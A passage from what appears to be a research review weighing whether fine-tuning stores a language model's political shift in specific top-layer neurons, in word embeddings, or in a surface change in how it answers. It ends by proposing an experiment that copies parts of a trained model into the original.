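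Neurons are probably part of how training changes a model's politics. The neurons Zhang and colleagues found are mostly in the top layers, and *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites work that finds the final layers critical for following instructions. But most of the political shift still occurred when those neurons were frozen, so it can also happen elsewhere in the model. The embedding account has the least support, since its main political evidence is three hand-picked pairs of words in one small model.

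The surface account is less certain to hold for longer training on political text, which could teach a model new arguments and associations as well as a new way of answering. None of these studies tests all three accounts on the same model. A researcher could do so by training a model on left-wing or right-wing text and then copying parts of the trained model into the original, starting with the word embeddings, then the selected neurons, then whole layers. If copying one part made the original give the new answers on topics absent from the training text, that part would be the best candidate for where the change is stored. If the original gave the new answers only when all the changes were copied, the stance would probably be spread across the network.
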